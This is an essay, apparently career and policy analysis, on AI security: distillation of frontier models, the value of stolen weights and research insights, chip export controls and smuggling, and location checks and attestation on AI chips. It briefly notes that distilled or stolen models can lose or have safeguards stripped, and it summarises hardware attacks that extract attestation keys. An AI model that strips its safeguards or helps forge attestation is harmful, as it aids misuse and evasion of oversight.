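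Some of its details also can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out. If Anthropic counted correctly, DeepSeek had only about 1% as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax did, so the companies may depend on distillation to very different degrees. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations in the spring. There is good evidence that large-scale distillation happens, but much less evidence about how much of China's progress it explains.

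### What distillation leaves behind

A student model usually learns some of its teacher's abilities much better than others, so one test can overstate how well distillation worked. Epoch AI compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it. The largest scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 62% on a set of difficult science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

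Epoch AI roughly guessed that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation lets a company reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. But Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch AI doubted that distillation could make up for that difference. A White House memo of April 2026, quoted in Defense One (2026), also said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks.

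The NSA, CISA and FBI say, for example, that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish, so Kimi K3 is probably further behind than these results show.

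Some abilities are hard to pass from one model to another through examples. A model generally has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings, so a developer copying another model's abilities must still build practice environments and pay for that training. Small models trained on another model's examples also tend to store fewer facts.

Distillation also may not carry over the teacher model's safeguards. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep them, though it has a commercial interest in making distillation sound dangerous. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested for comparison, but this may be because Z.AI put less effort into safeguards. Either way, a weaker copy with few safeguards could be more useful than the original to somebody planning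 a biological attack.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A rival can also learn how a model was made. RAND extended its work on weights to this problem in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts to describe 44 ways of obtaining algorithmic insights. Most also apply to weights. Six are new, including questioning former employees, drawing secrets out of current ones in casual conversation, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

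Insights are harder to guard than weights because a company can't keep them in one place. A company can restrict weights to a few servers, but its methods are in code on laptops, in documents and messages, and in its researchers' memories. Some of the most valuable insights are very short. Participants in the workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't prevent such a leak. The experts worried most about human sources, and they rated former employees as a feasible source even for amateurs.

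RAND also proposed five security levels for research insights, which build on its levels for weights. The lower two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third formally divides research into compartments and bans personal devices from that research. At the fourth, staff must report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel, and secure research areas have no wireless internet. The fifth requires government-style vetting, forbids remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. It also forbids anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward for researchers who need to combine ideas from several fields.

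Few AI companies could accept the top two levels without losing their researchers. This supports Brundage's advice to give up on protecting most insights and concentrate on the weights. RAND did not say which insights deserve protection or estimate how much harm the theft of any particular one would do.

Weights and insights are valuable to a thief in different ways. Someone with the weights can use the model at once, while an insight can improve every model its new owner trains, but only if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. RAND cites research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a method that cut a rival's compute needs in half would be worth eight months of ordinary progress. Methods that together cut them tenfold would be worth

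8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

if the rival could not have learned them any other way.

AI abilities can usually spread without anyone stealing weights. One reply to Ladish and Heim's 2022 post was that little research travels between AI labs by espionage. Researchers publish, change jobs and gossip, and a company that knows something is possible can often work out how to do it. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute.

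The reply is hard to verify because successful espionage tends to stay hidden, but some spending figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If spies were bringing them complete recipes, the companies would have less need to experiment. Even if espionage is rare now, it may not stay rare, because as American companies publish less, their remaining secrets become more valuable to steal.

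### A few months behind

A rival that can't copy a frontier model can wait for an open-weight one to match it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. This was still its latest general estimate in late November.

In hacking, the delay is similar or somewhat longer. Three organisations using different tests all found a lag of between four and seven months. In July, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, and about as good overall as one from the previous December.

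This limits what a thief gains by stealing a model that is already on sale:

months gained = (months until an equally good model is free to download) − (months needed to steal the weights and get them running)

Suppose the free model is four months away and the thief needs one month to get the stolen model running. Copying the weights over a weekend would put the thief about three months ahead. If limits on outgoing data stretched the copying to 58 days, as in the earlier example of a compressed two-terabyte model, the lead would shrink to about one month. If they stretched it to 231 days, the thief would do better to wait for the free model.

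A short lag therefore makes weights less worth stealing but also easier to protect, because security staff only need to delay a thief for a few months.

Some kinds of misuse already don't require stealing model weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A criminal can download the model to do this, so better security at Anthropic or OpenAI won't prevent it.

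But the published estimates measure how long ago frontier models had the abilities that open-weight models have now, while a thief cares how long open-weight models will take to match today's frontier models. These two lags can be very different if progress comes in jumps. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the leap in hacking ability that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

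The lag also depends on companies' choices. Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta was wavering. Some open-weight developers have kept up partly by distilling closed models. If American companies get better at preventing distillation, or their rivals stop publishing weights, the lag could grow and stealing a model would become more worthwhile.

### What only a thief can get

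Distillers can copy only models they can query, and companies often have better models that they haven't released. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for about two months in 2026, and Axios reported that its staff were heavily using another unreleased model later that year. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before selling anything as good, and open-weight developers need another four months to match it. Someone who stole the model at the start could be up to ten months ahead of those developers.

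If companies limit distillation by reserving their best models for themselves or a few trusted customers, more of their lead will depend on keeping the weights secret, which would be a reason to spend more on preventing theft.

A thief also gets the whole model, including abilities that a distiller wouldn't know to ask about. The thief still needs enough chips to run it, but doesn't have to train a student model or choose which skills to copy. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so protecting the weights helps protect those methods too.

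AI companies often use their unreleased models to help build the next generation. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI was speeding up the leading companies' research noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. A rival that stole an unreleased model could use it in its own research, and might then still benefit from the theft long after open-weight developers had matched the model.

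AI companies have also begun to hold dangerous discoveries made by their models. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

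Keeping such a finding secret is much like protecting an algorithmic insight, since a spy might need only a few pages of notes. Protecting the weights matters too, because a thief could remove the new safeguards from a stolen model and ask it to find the weaknesses again. Rivals' models may eventually find them without any theft, so here too security mainly provides a delay. The delay is valuable if banks and governments use it to replace vulnerable encryption.

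### Measuring what a theft is worth

Much of this dispute comes down to a number that nobody has measured well: how many months of progress a thief would gain. Public figures allow a crude estimate of how much rivals already gain without stealing weights. According to the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods multiply the effective compute behind frontier models by about three each year, and larger training runs multiply it by another five, or 15 in total. A company with the same methods but a tenth of the compute should therefore be behind by

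ln(10) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. The measured lag is four to seven. Distillation, unusually efficient training and tuning for benchmarks might account for the other three to six months, though the calculation can't separate them, and not every open-weight developer has exactly a tenth of the leaders' compute.

An AI company could get a better answer from an experiment. It could give one team access to its model only through the public interface, a second team a written account of its methods, and a third the weights. Each team would have the same number of chips and try to match the original model on tests the team had not seen. The difference between the first and third teams' times would show how much time stealing the weights saves compared with distillation. Repeating the experiment with an unreleased model, which the first team could not query, would show how much more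 a thief would gain before release.

Governments could help by finding out how much each accused company relies on distillation. Just Security considered evidence on this point particularly important. In April 2026, a US House committee approved a bill that would require an official assessment of the distillation campaigns.

If stealing weights saved a thief only a month or two more than access to the interface would, a security specialist would probably do more good by detecting distillation or containing a company's own AI. If stealing an unreleased model saved a year, protecting it would be among the most useful jobs in the company, even if everything on public sale leaked within months.

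## Whether controls on chips work, and what expertise they lack

Anyone who steals a model's weights, or trains a copy on its answers, still needs chips to run the result. The United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China since October 2022, but many have reached China anyway. Chip specialists could help where this happened because technology was missing or too few people were enforcing the rules. But some chips got through because governments loosened the rules or companies lobbied against them, and more experts would have made little difference in those cases.

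### How an export licence works

An exporter starts by classifying the chip. American rules now use total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category for data-centre chips starts at 4,800.

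The exporter then checks who is buying. Since 2023 it has needed a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified this in guidance on 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

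Officials judge each licence application against a published policy, which can matter more than the technical threshold. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and have the chips tested in the United States. The Chinese buyer must vet its own customers and keep blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

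After the sale, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and several small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if an order is suspicious. Foreign resellers are liable too, but BIS would often need help from their governments to see their records.

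BIS is short of money and modern technology, which limits how well it can check compliance with chip export controls. But the largest changes to licensing were political choices. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Chip experts can tell officials how much an H200 would add to China's computing power, but the officials decide whether to allow the sale.

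### Smuggling and how to catch it

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smuggling at the low end of that range would be a minor problem, but at the high end it would mean the controls had seriously failed. The central estimate is smaller than the 237,000 A800s and H800s that Nvidia had sold legally by the end of 2023.

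Chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A year earlier the US Justice Department had announced a case against a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, an Asian data-centre company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed had $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

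A 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, two of them employees, shows how inspectors may be deceived. Prosecutors allege that the men sent servers to China and replaced them with nonworking replicas that had genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. When inspectors came, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check people's credentials and test whether the equipment runs.

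They compare several ways to check that chips are still where they should be:

| Check | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Following a sample of chips through export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive, and replicas can fool a careless inspector |
| Inspecting it by live video | Medium | AI-generated footage |
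| Demanding that the owner return random chips | High | Needs a register of chips and secure places to receive them |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Reveals nothing until somebody installs and connects the chip |

The return scheme is simple. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a customer has bought 10,000 chips and passed 5% of them to China. If BIS asks for 50, the chance that it picks at least one of the missing chips is

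1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Returning 50 chips out of 10,000, or 0.5%, shouldn't be much of a burden. Staff at an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 AI chips already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults.

These checks mainly lack staff. Inspectors need to recognise a swapped serial number or a dummy server, but they don't need to design chips, and one specialist could train many of them. BIS could also accredit private auditors, which would create jobs outside government. The return scheme also needs a political decision, because BIS has no central register of who owns which chip, and creating one would require other countries to cooperate.

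### Chips that never enter China

Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them from a data centre in another country and send it work over the internet. Until late 2026, American rules did little to prevent this, even though the company could train much the same model this way as with chips in Shanghai.

BIS (2026) said a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that were already serving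 them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) at one data centre, or across several that work together as one. Training a model the size of Grok 4 on 760 H100s would take about 50 years, assuming they ran at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations. So the threshold is low enough to stop anyone training a frontier model at a single site without a licence. But a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of 100 separate data centres. Training one large model that way would be very inefficient, because the connections between sites are slow. Running a finished model would be much easier, since each site could serve its own users.

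The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Although it tightens controls on chips, it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category that would have controlled model weights.

Nvidia had already begun to pressure its customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This test is crude, because a large cloud company could meet it while renting tens of thousands of chips to Chinese developers.

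Political obstacles held up a rule on remote access for years. Now that the government has one, it will also need experts who can decide when two data centres count as linked and spot a group of shell companies that together rent enough chips for a large training run. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not its own staff. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as important subjects to comment on. Commenting gives specialists outside government an unusually direct way to influence a rule.

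### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Some of the best evidence that the controls have worked comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese companies also buy chips from smugglers and rent them abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they could get enough at home. Epoch AI estimates that China has received only about a tenth of the world's new AI compute since 2022.

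Others think the controls have failed. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Huawei now makes a noticeable share of the world's AI chips, and the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, are only months behind the frontier.

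A short lag doesn't show that controls had no effect, because without them it might have been shorter still. One can roughly estimate the difference from the growth rates behind the earlier estimate of a ten-month lag, under which the effective compute behind frontier models grows about 15-fold a year. If Chinese developers would have had three times as much compute without the controls, the controls cost them

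ln(3) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.41 years

or about five months. The threefold figure is a guess, and the true one depends on how much money and electricity the developers could have found. But the result would be three months for a doubling and ten for a tenfold increase, so the effect is probably months rather than years. The same arithmetic limits what better enforcement could achieve. If smuggled and rented chips supply half of a developer's compute, cutting off both would set it back about three months. The setback would grow if the developer continued to fall further behind in compute.

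Comparing the best models' test scores also misses part of the effect of chip controls, because the scores barely depend on how many copies a developer can run. A developer with a tenth as many chips may train a model that is nearly as good, but can run only about a tenth as many copies of it. That matters a great deal if the copies are writing code or doing AI research.

Both sides are judging controls that had large gaps. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 for about a year, and renting chips abroad was easy until November 2026. These four years therefore provide little evidence about what strict controls would do. They do show that companies have time to find new gaps when a government closes them one at a time.

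### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification could close one of these gaps by showing that a chip sold to Malaysia is still there. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key its maker stored in it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no farther away than

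300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. Receiving this reply at a landmark in Singapore could rule out a data centre in mainland China, since even Hainan, an island off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 km away.

The owner can delay a reply, for example by sending it along a roundabout route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A smuggler can therefore hide where a chip is but can't make one in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, unless somebody has copied the chip's key so that another computer in Singapore could answer in its place.

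Avellar and Grunewald warn that people could also speed up replies by using private fibre and other fast connections. This could defeat an estimate tighter than the 1,500 km limit, but not the limit itself, which is set by physics. Suppose a regulator assumes that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond, because ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits at routers. It would conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip was within 500 km, but a chip 900 km away on a direct line could reply just as fast. An attacker could also fool a regulator by taking control of the landmark and falsifying its measurements.

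More landmarks give a better estimate, but it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. It is harder to tell which country a chip is in near a border, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining several methods there.

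The basic system is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. By comparison, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026 just from selling its less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal. Researchers have already built a rough version of the system for the H100.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software combines reply times with other data from the servers. At the time, it covered more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about 1% of the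 AI chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025. Nvidia also announced a new head of compliance who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

Smugglers won't install Fleet Intelligence, so its main use is to show which chips have stopped responding. Investigators then have to find out whether those chips are broken, in storage or in China. This also requires a reliable list of the chips that should be responding.

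The obstacle to basic location checks was political more than technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the rules, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Engineers still have plenty of work to do protecting the keys and making the measurements harder to spoof, but a lack of experts doesn't explain why exported chips had no location checks for so long.

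### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and that autumn congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would require businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week.

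The bill contains two other measures on chips. One would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for 18 months. That measure would also write licensing for remote access into law and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The other measure, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict more sales of the machines that make chips. Negotiators softened it, so companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from it completely.

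The Chip Security Act leaves most of the technical choices to the Commerce Department. Under the version the committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be timed replies or "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who claims no experience in law, objects that this wording doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Faisal's December description of the bill also had Commerce choosing between location tracking and inventory monitoring.

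If the bill passes, the political obstacle will largely disappear and the shortage of expertise will matter more. The Commerce Department would need people who can tell whether a chipmaker's proposed mechanism would catch a competent smuggler or only an honest mistake. They would have about a year to help the department choose a mechanism, which is too little time for someone who hasn't started a degree to train and contribute.

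### What a chip can prove about itself

A timed reply shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. Remote attestation is a way for a chip to prove what it is and what software it runs. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, and of any other software the check covers.
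3. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, and the hash against a list of approved software.

If the software on that list limits the chip's use or keeps records for inspectors, as in Shavit's scheme, attestation shows that nobody has replaced it. Cloud customers who use confidential computing already use attestation to check that a machine is in the protected mode that hides their data from the machine's owner.

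In 2025 several university teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protected modes of widely used processors, often with cheap equipment. In a project called TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company extracted secret attestation keys from server processors, which let them forge reports that a machine was running in its protected mode. They also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relied partly on the server's processor, though they did not extract a key from an AI chip.

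Chipmakers generally replied that they had not designed these modes to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable if the customer is a bank renting computers from a reputable cloud company, whose staff are unlikely to tamper with the hardware. Under export controls and treaties, however, the suspect is the chip's owner, who has years to work on it in private. A government that relied on attestation alone might accept a forged report from an owner who had extracted the chip's key.

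The findings also matter for protecting model weights, because several plans for stronger security use confidential computing to keep weights secret from staff and cloud providers. Confidential computing still makes theft harder, especially over the internet, but it can't replace guards and locked rooms. Inspectors can likewise supplement attestation by using tamper-evident seals and requiring owners to hand in randomly chosen chips, since an owner can't hand in a copied key instead of a chip.

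Attestation needs more engineering work. Somebody has to design keys that chip owners can't extract and packaging that shows when they have tried, then pay skilled attackers to test both. This takes chip design, cryptography and experience breaking hardware, and the need for these skills is one of the clearest arguments for the career. The work suits information security people as well as chip experts, because hardware security specialists routinely look for such flaws.

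### Chips that enforce the limits

The most ambitious proposals would have chips block forbidden work. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, is an early example that 80,000 Hours recommends. It proposes a security module on each chip to check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, that the chip has a current one. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from working. A smuggled chip would therefore become useless when its licence ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a variant in which a chip determines its location and restricts itself in a country subject to export controls.

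CNAS pointed out that phones and AI chips already had many of the necessary parts, such as firmware that runs only with the manufacturer's signature, but these parts were not strong enough to resist a state that owned the chip. An operating licence also controls only whether a chip works, not what it is used for.

In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues published a more adaptable design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor beside the AI chip would monitor its instructions and the data passing through it, and block anything that broke agreed rules. Opening the sealed enclosure would disable the device. The rules might cap the size of a training run, and governments could change them later if all the required parties approved. A country could inspect the design to check that the processor enforced those rules and nothing else.

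Much of the engineering has not been done yet. The enclosure has to let out a kilowatt of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. The second processor has to recognise a large training run even if the owner splits it into pieces or disguises it as other work. It must also keep up with the AI chip, or buyers will lose performance they have paid for. Anyone who stole the keys that authorise new rules could disable a country's AI chips at once.

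The political problem is at least as hard. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that they never should. Buyers who suspect that a foreign government can turn off their chips have a reason to choose a competitor's, so a chipmaker is unlikely to add such a control unless its rivals have to do the same. An open design might reassure buyers, but only if they believe that the factory followed it.

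Older chips without the feature are less of a problem than they seem, because the industry is growing so fast. If the computing power of the chips sold continues to double every nine months, so does the total ever sold, and the share with the feature after *t* months is

1 − 2^(−t/9)

or half after nine months and three-quarters after 18. Most of the delay would come earlier, since a new chip takes years to design and an enclosure needs long testing before anyone should trust it. Specialists would therefore have to start well before governments agreed to use their work, and some of them would spend years on a device that no government ever asked for.

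## Whether security specialists are scarce

Much of the case for a security career depends on specialists being scarce. That could mean a shortage among employers in general, at AI companies, or at organisations focused on catastrophic risk. Evidence of one shortage may not be evidence of the others. For example, a hospital being unable to afford a second security analyst doesn't suggest that Anthropic struggles to hire cryptographers.

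### The missing 4.8 million

The best-known figure comes from ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals that also runs the CISSP, a leading certification in the field. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put the world's workforce gap at 4,763,963 people, 19% more than the year before. A workforce gap is an estimate of how many more workers employers need than are available. ISC2 calculates it as

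workforce gap = (staff employers want over the next year − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose employers in a small country want 1,500 security staff and have 1,000. If 150 people are about to enter the profession and 50 are about to leave, the gap is 500 − 100 = 400.

ISC2 estimates how many staff employers want largely by asking people who work in security. In 2024 it surveyed 15,852 of them and combined their answers with official statistics on American businesses. It then used the American result as the baseline for the rest of the world, because most countries had no reliable figures. An estimate built this way probably isn't accurate to within a hundred thousand people. The gap also includes China and India, while ISC2's estimate of the existing workforce, 5.5 million, leaves them out, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the world needs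 almost twice as many security staff.

ISC2 says that the gap ignores whether employers have the money to hire and is not an estimate of job openings. Suppose a hospital's security team has 10 people and a budget for only 10, but its manager thinks it needs 15. The hospital adds five to the gap but has no vacancies. If a college trained five more analysts, the hospital wouldn't hire any of them. Economists would normally call this a shortage only if the hospital offered the going wage for five more analysts and couldn't find them.

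In 2024 many employers were more like this hospital. A quarter of those surveyed reported layoffs in their security departments, and 37% reported budget cuts. The gap reached its highest level that year, even though the workforce grew by only 0.1%, down from 8.7% the year before. Respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of staff shortages, whereas in 2023 it had been failure to find the right people.

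The next edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), gave no figure for the gap. According to MeriTalk, this was the first time ISC2 had declined to publish one. ISC2 explained that respondents were now more concerned about a lack of skills than a lack of staff. In the survey, 59% said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. The skills they most often lacked were AI and cloud security. The share who thought their team was the right size rose from 30% to 34%.

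SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) found the same shift. SANS, a training company, asked 947 security leaders and recruiters which was worse, not having the right staff or not having enough, and 60% said not having the right staff. The margin had grown from four percentage points to 20 in a year. This change matters to anyone thinking of joining the field, partly because a team that lacks a skill can sometimes teach it to someone it already employs.

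### Counting job adverts

CyberSeek, a joint project of a US government programme, the data company Lightcast and the certification body CompTIA, counts cybersecurity job adverts. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reported 514,359 US adverts in the year to April 2025. That was 12% more than the year before, but a third fewer than the 769,736 that ExecutiveGov reported for the year to September 2022.

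Adverts at least show that an employer intends to hire. But CyberSeek includes other technical jobs that require a lot of security knowledge, and it adds up a year's listings. If each advert stayed up for two months, only about 86,000 would be open at any time.

CyberSeek also publishes a ratio of supply to demand, which was 74% in 2025. People often misread it. WRAL TechWire reported an earlier release with 663,434 adverts, a ratio of 69% and a gap of 466,225 workers, and explained the ratio as 69 workers for every 100 openings. If that were right, the gap would be 31% of 663,434, or about 206,000. The published gap instead implies that employers wanted

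466,225 ÷ (1 − 0.69) ≈ 1.5 million workers

and that the supply was just over a million. About 1.1 million people already worked in the field, so CyberSeek seems to be comparing people who have security jobs with all the jobs there are, filled and unfilled. If so, the ratio can't show how many qualified people are looking for work, and a reader can't use it to tell whether a newcomer would find any.

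CyberSeek also found that recruiting for security jobs takes 21% longer on average. This is better evidence of a real shortage, because it suggests that employers have some trouble finding the people they want even when they have the money.

### What employers pay

If employers were desperate for security staff, they should be bidding up pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, updated in August 2026, gives median pay of $129,180 in May 2025, which is 18% more than the median for all computer occupations but slightly less than software developers earn. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no pay rise in the past year and 57% had received a rise of 1% to 9%. Security staff are well paid, but on these figures the typical worker has limited power to demand more.

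The bureau counted 192,900 information security analysts in 2025 and expects their number to grow by 21% over ten years, compared with 3% for all occupations. It projects about 14,100 openings a year, of which roughly 4,000 would be new jobs and the rest would come from people retiring or changing occupation. CyberSeek's count of job adverts is 36 times the bureau's figure for annual openings, partly because it covers many more kinds of job and includes vacancies left by people who move to a similar job elsewhere.

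The supply can also grow quickly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, the number of full-time analysts rose from 45,000 in 2011 to 94,000 in 2017. A shortage in 2018, when Open Philanthropy began looking for a security expert, may have since eased for all but the most experienced people.

### The queue for junior jobs

Beginners have found it very hard to get security jobs. Lesley Carhart, who investigates attacks on critical infrastructure and mentors job seekers, described their situation in *Lesley, What Happened to the “Cybersecurity Skills Shortage”?* (2025). Carhart's colleagues in the United States were reporting 100 or more qualified candidates, after HR screening, for a single job in a security operations centre, where junior analysts traditionally sort through alerts. A strong applicant who would have found work within a month ten years earlier now needed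 about a year. To get an interview, applicants typically needed a degree, two years in general IT, a second-level certificate and some volunteer work in the security community.

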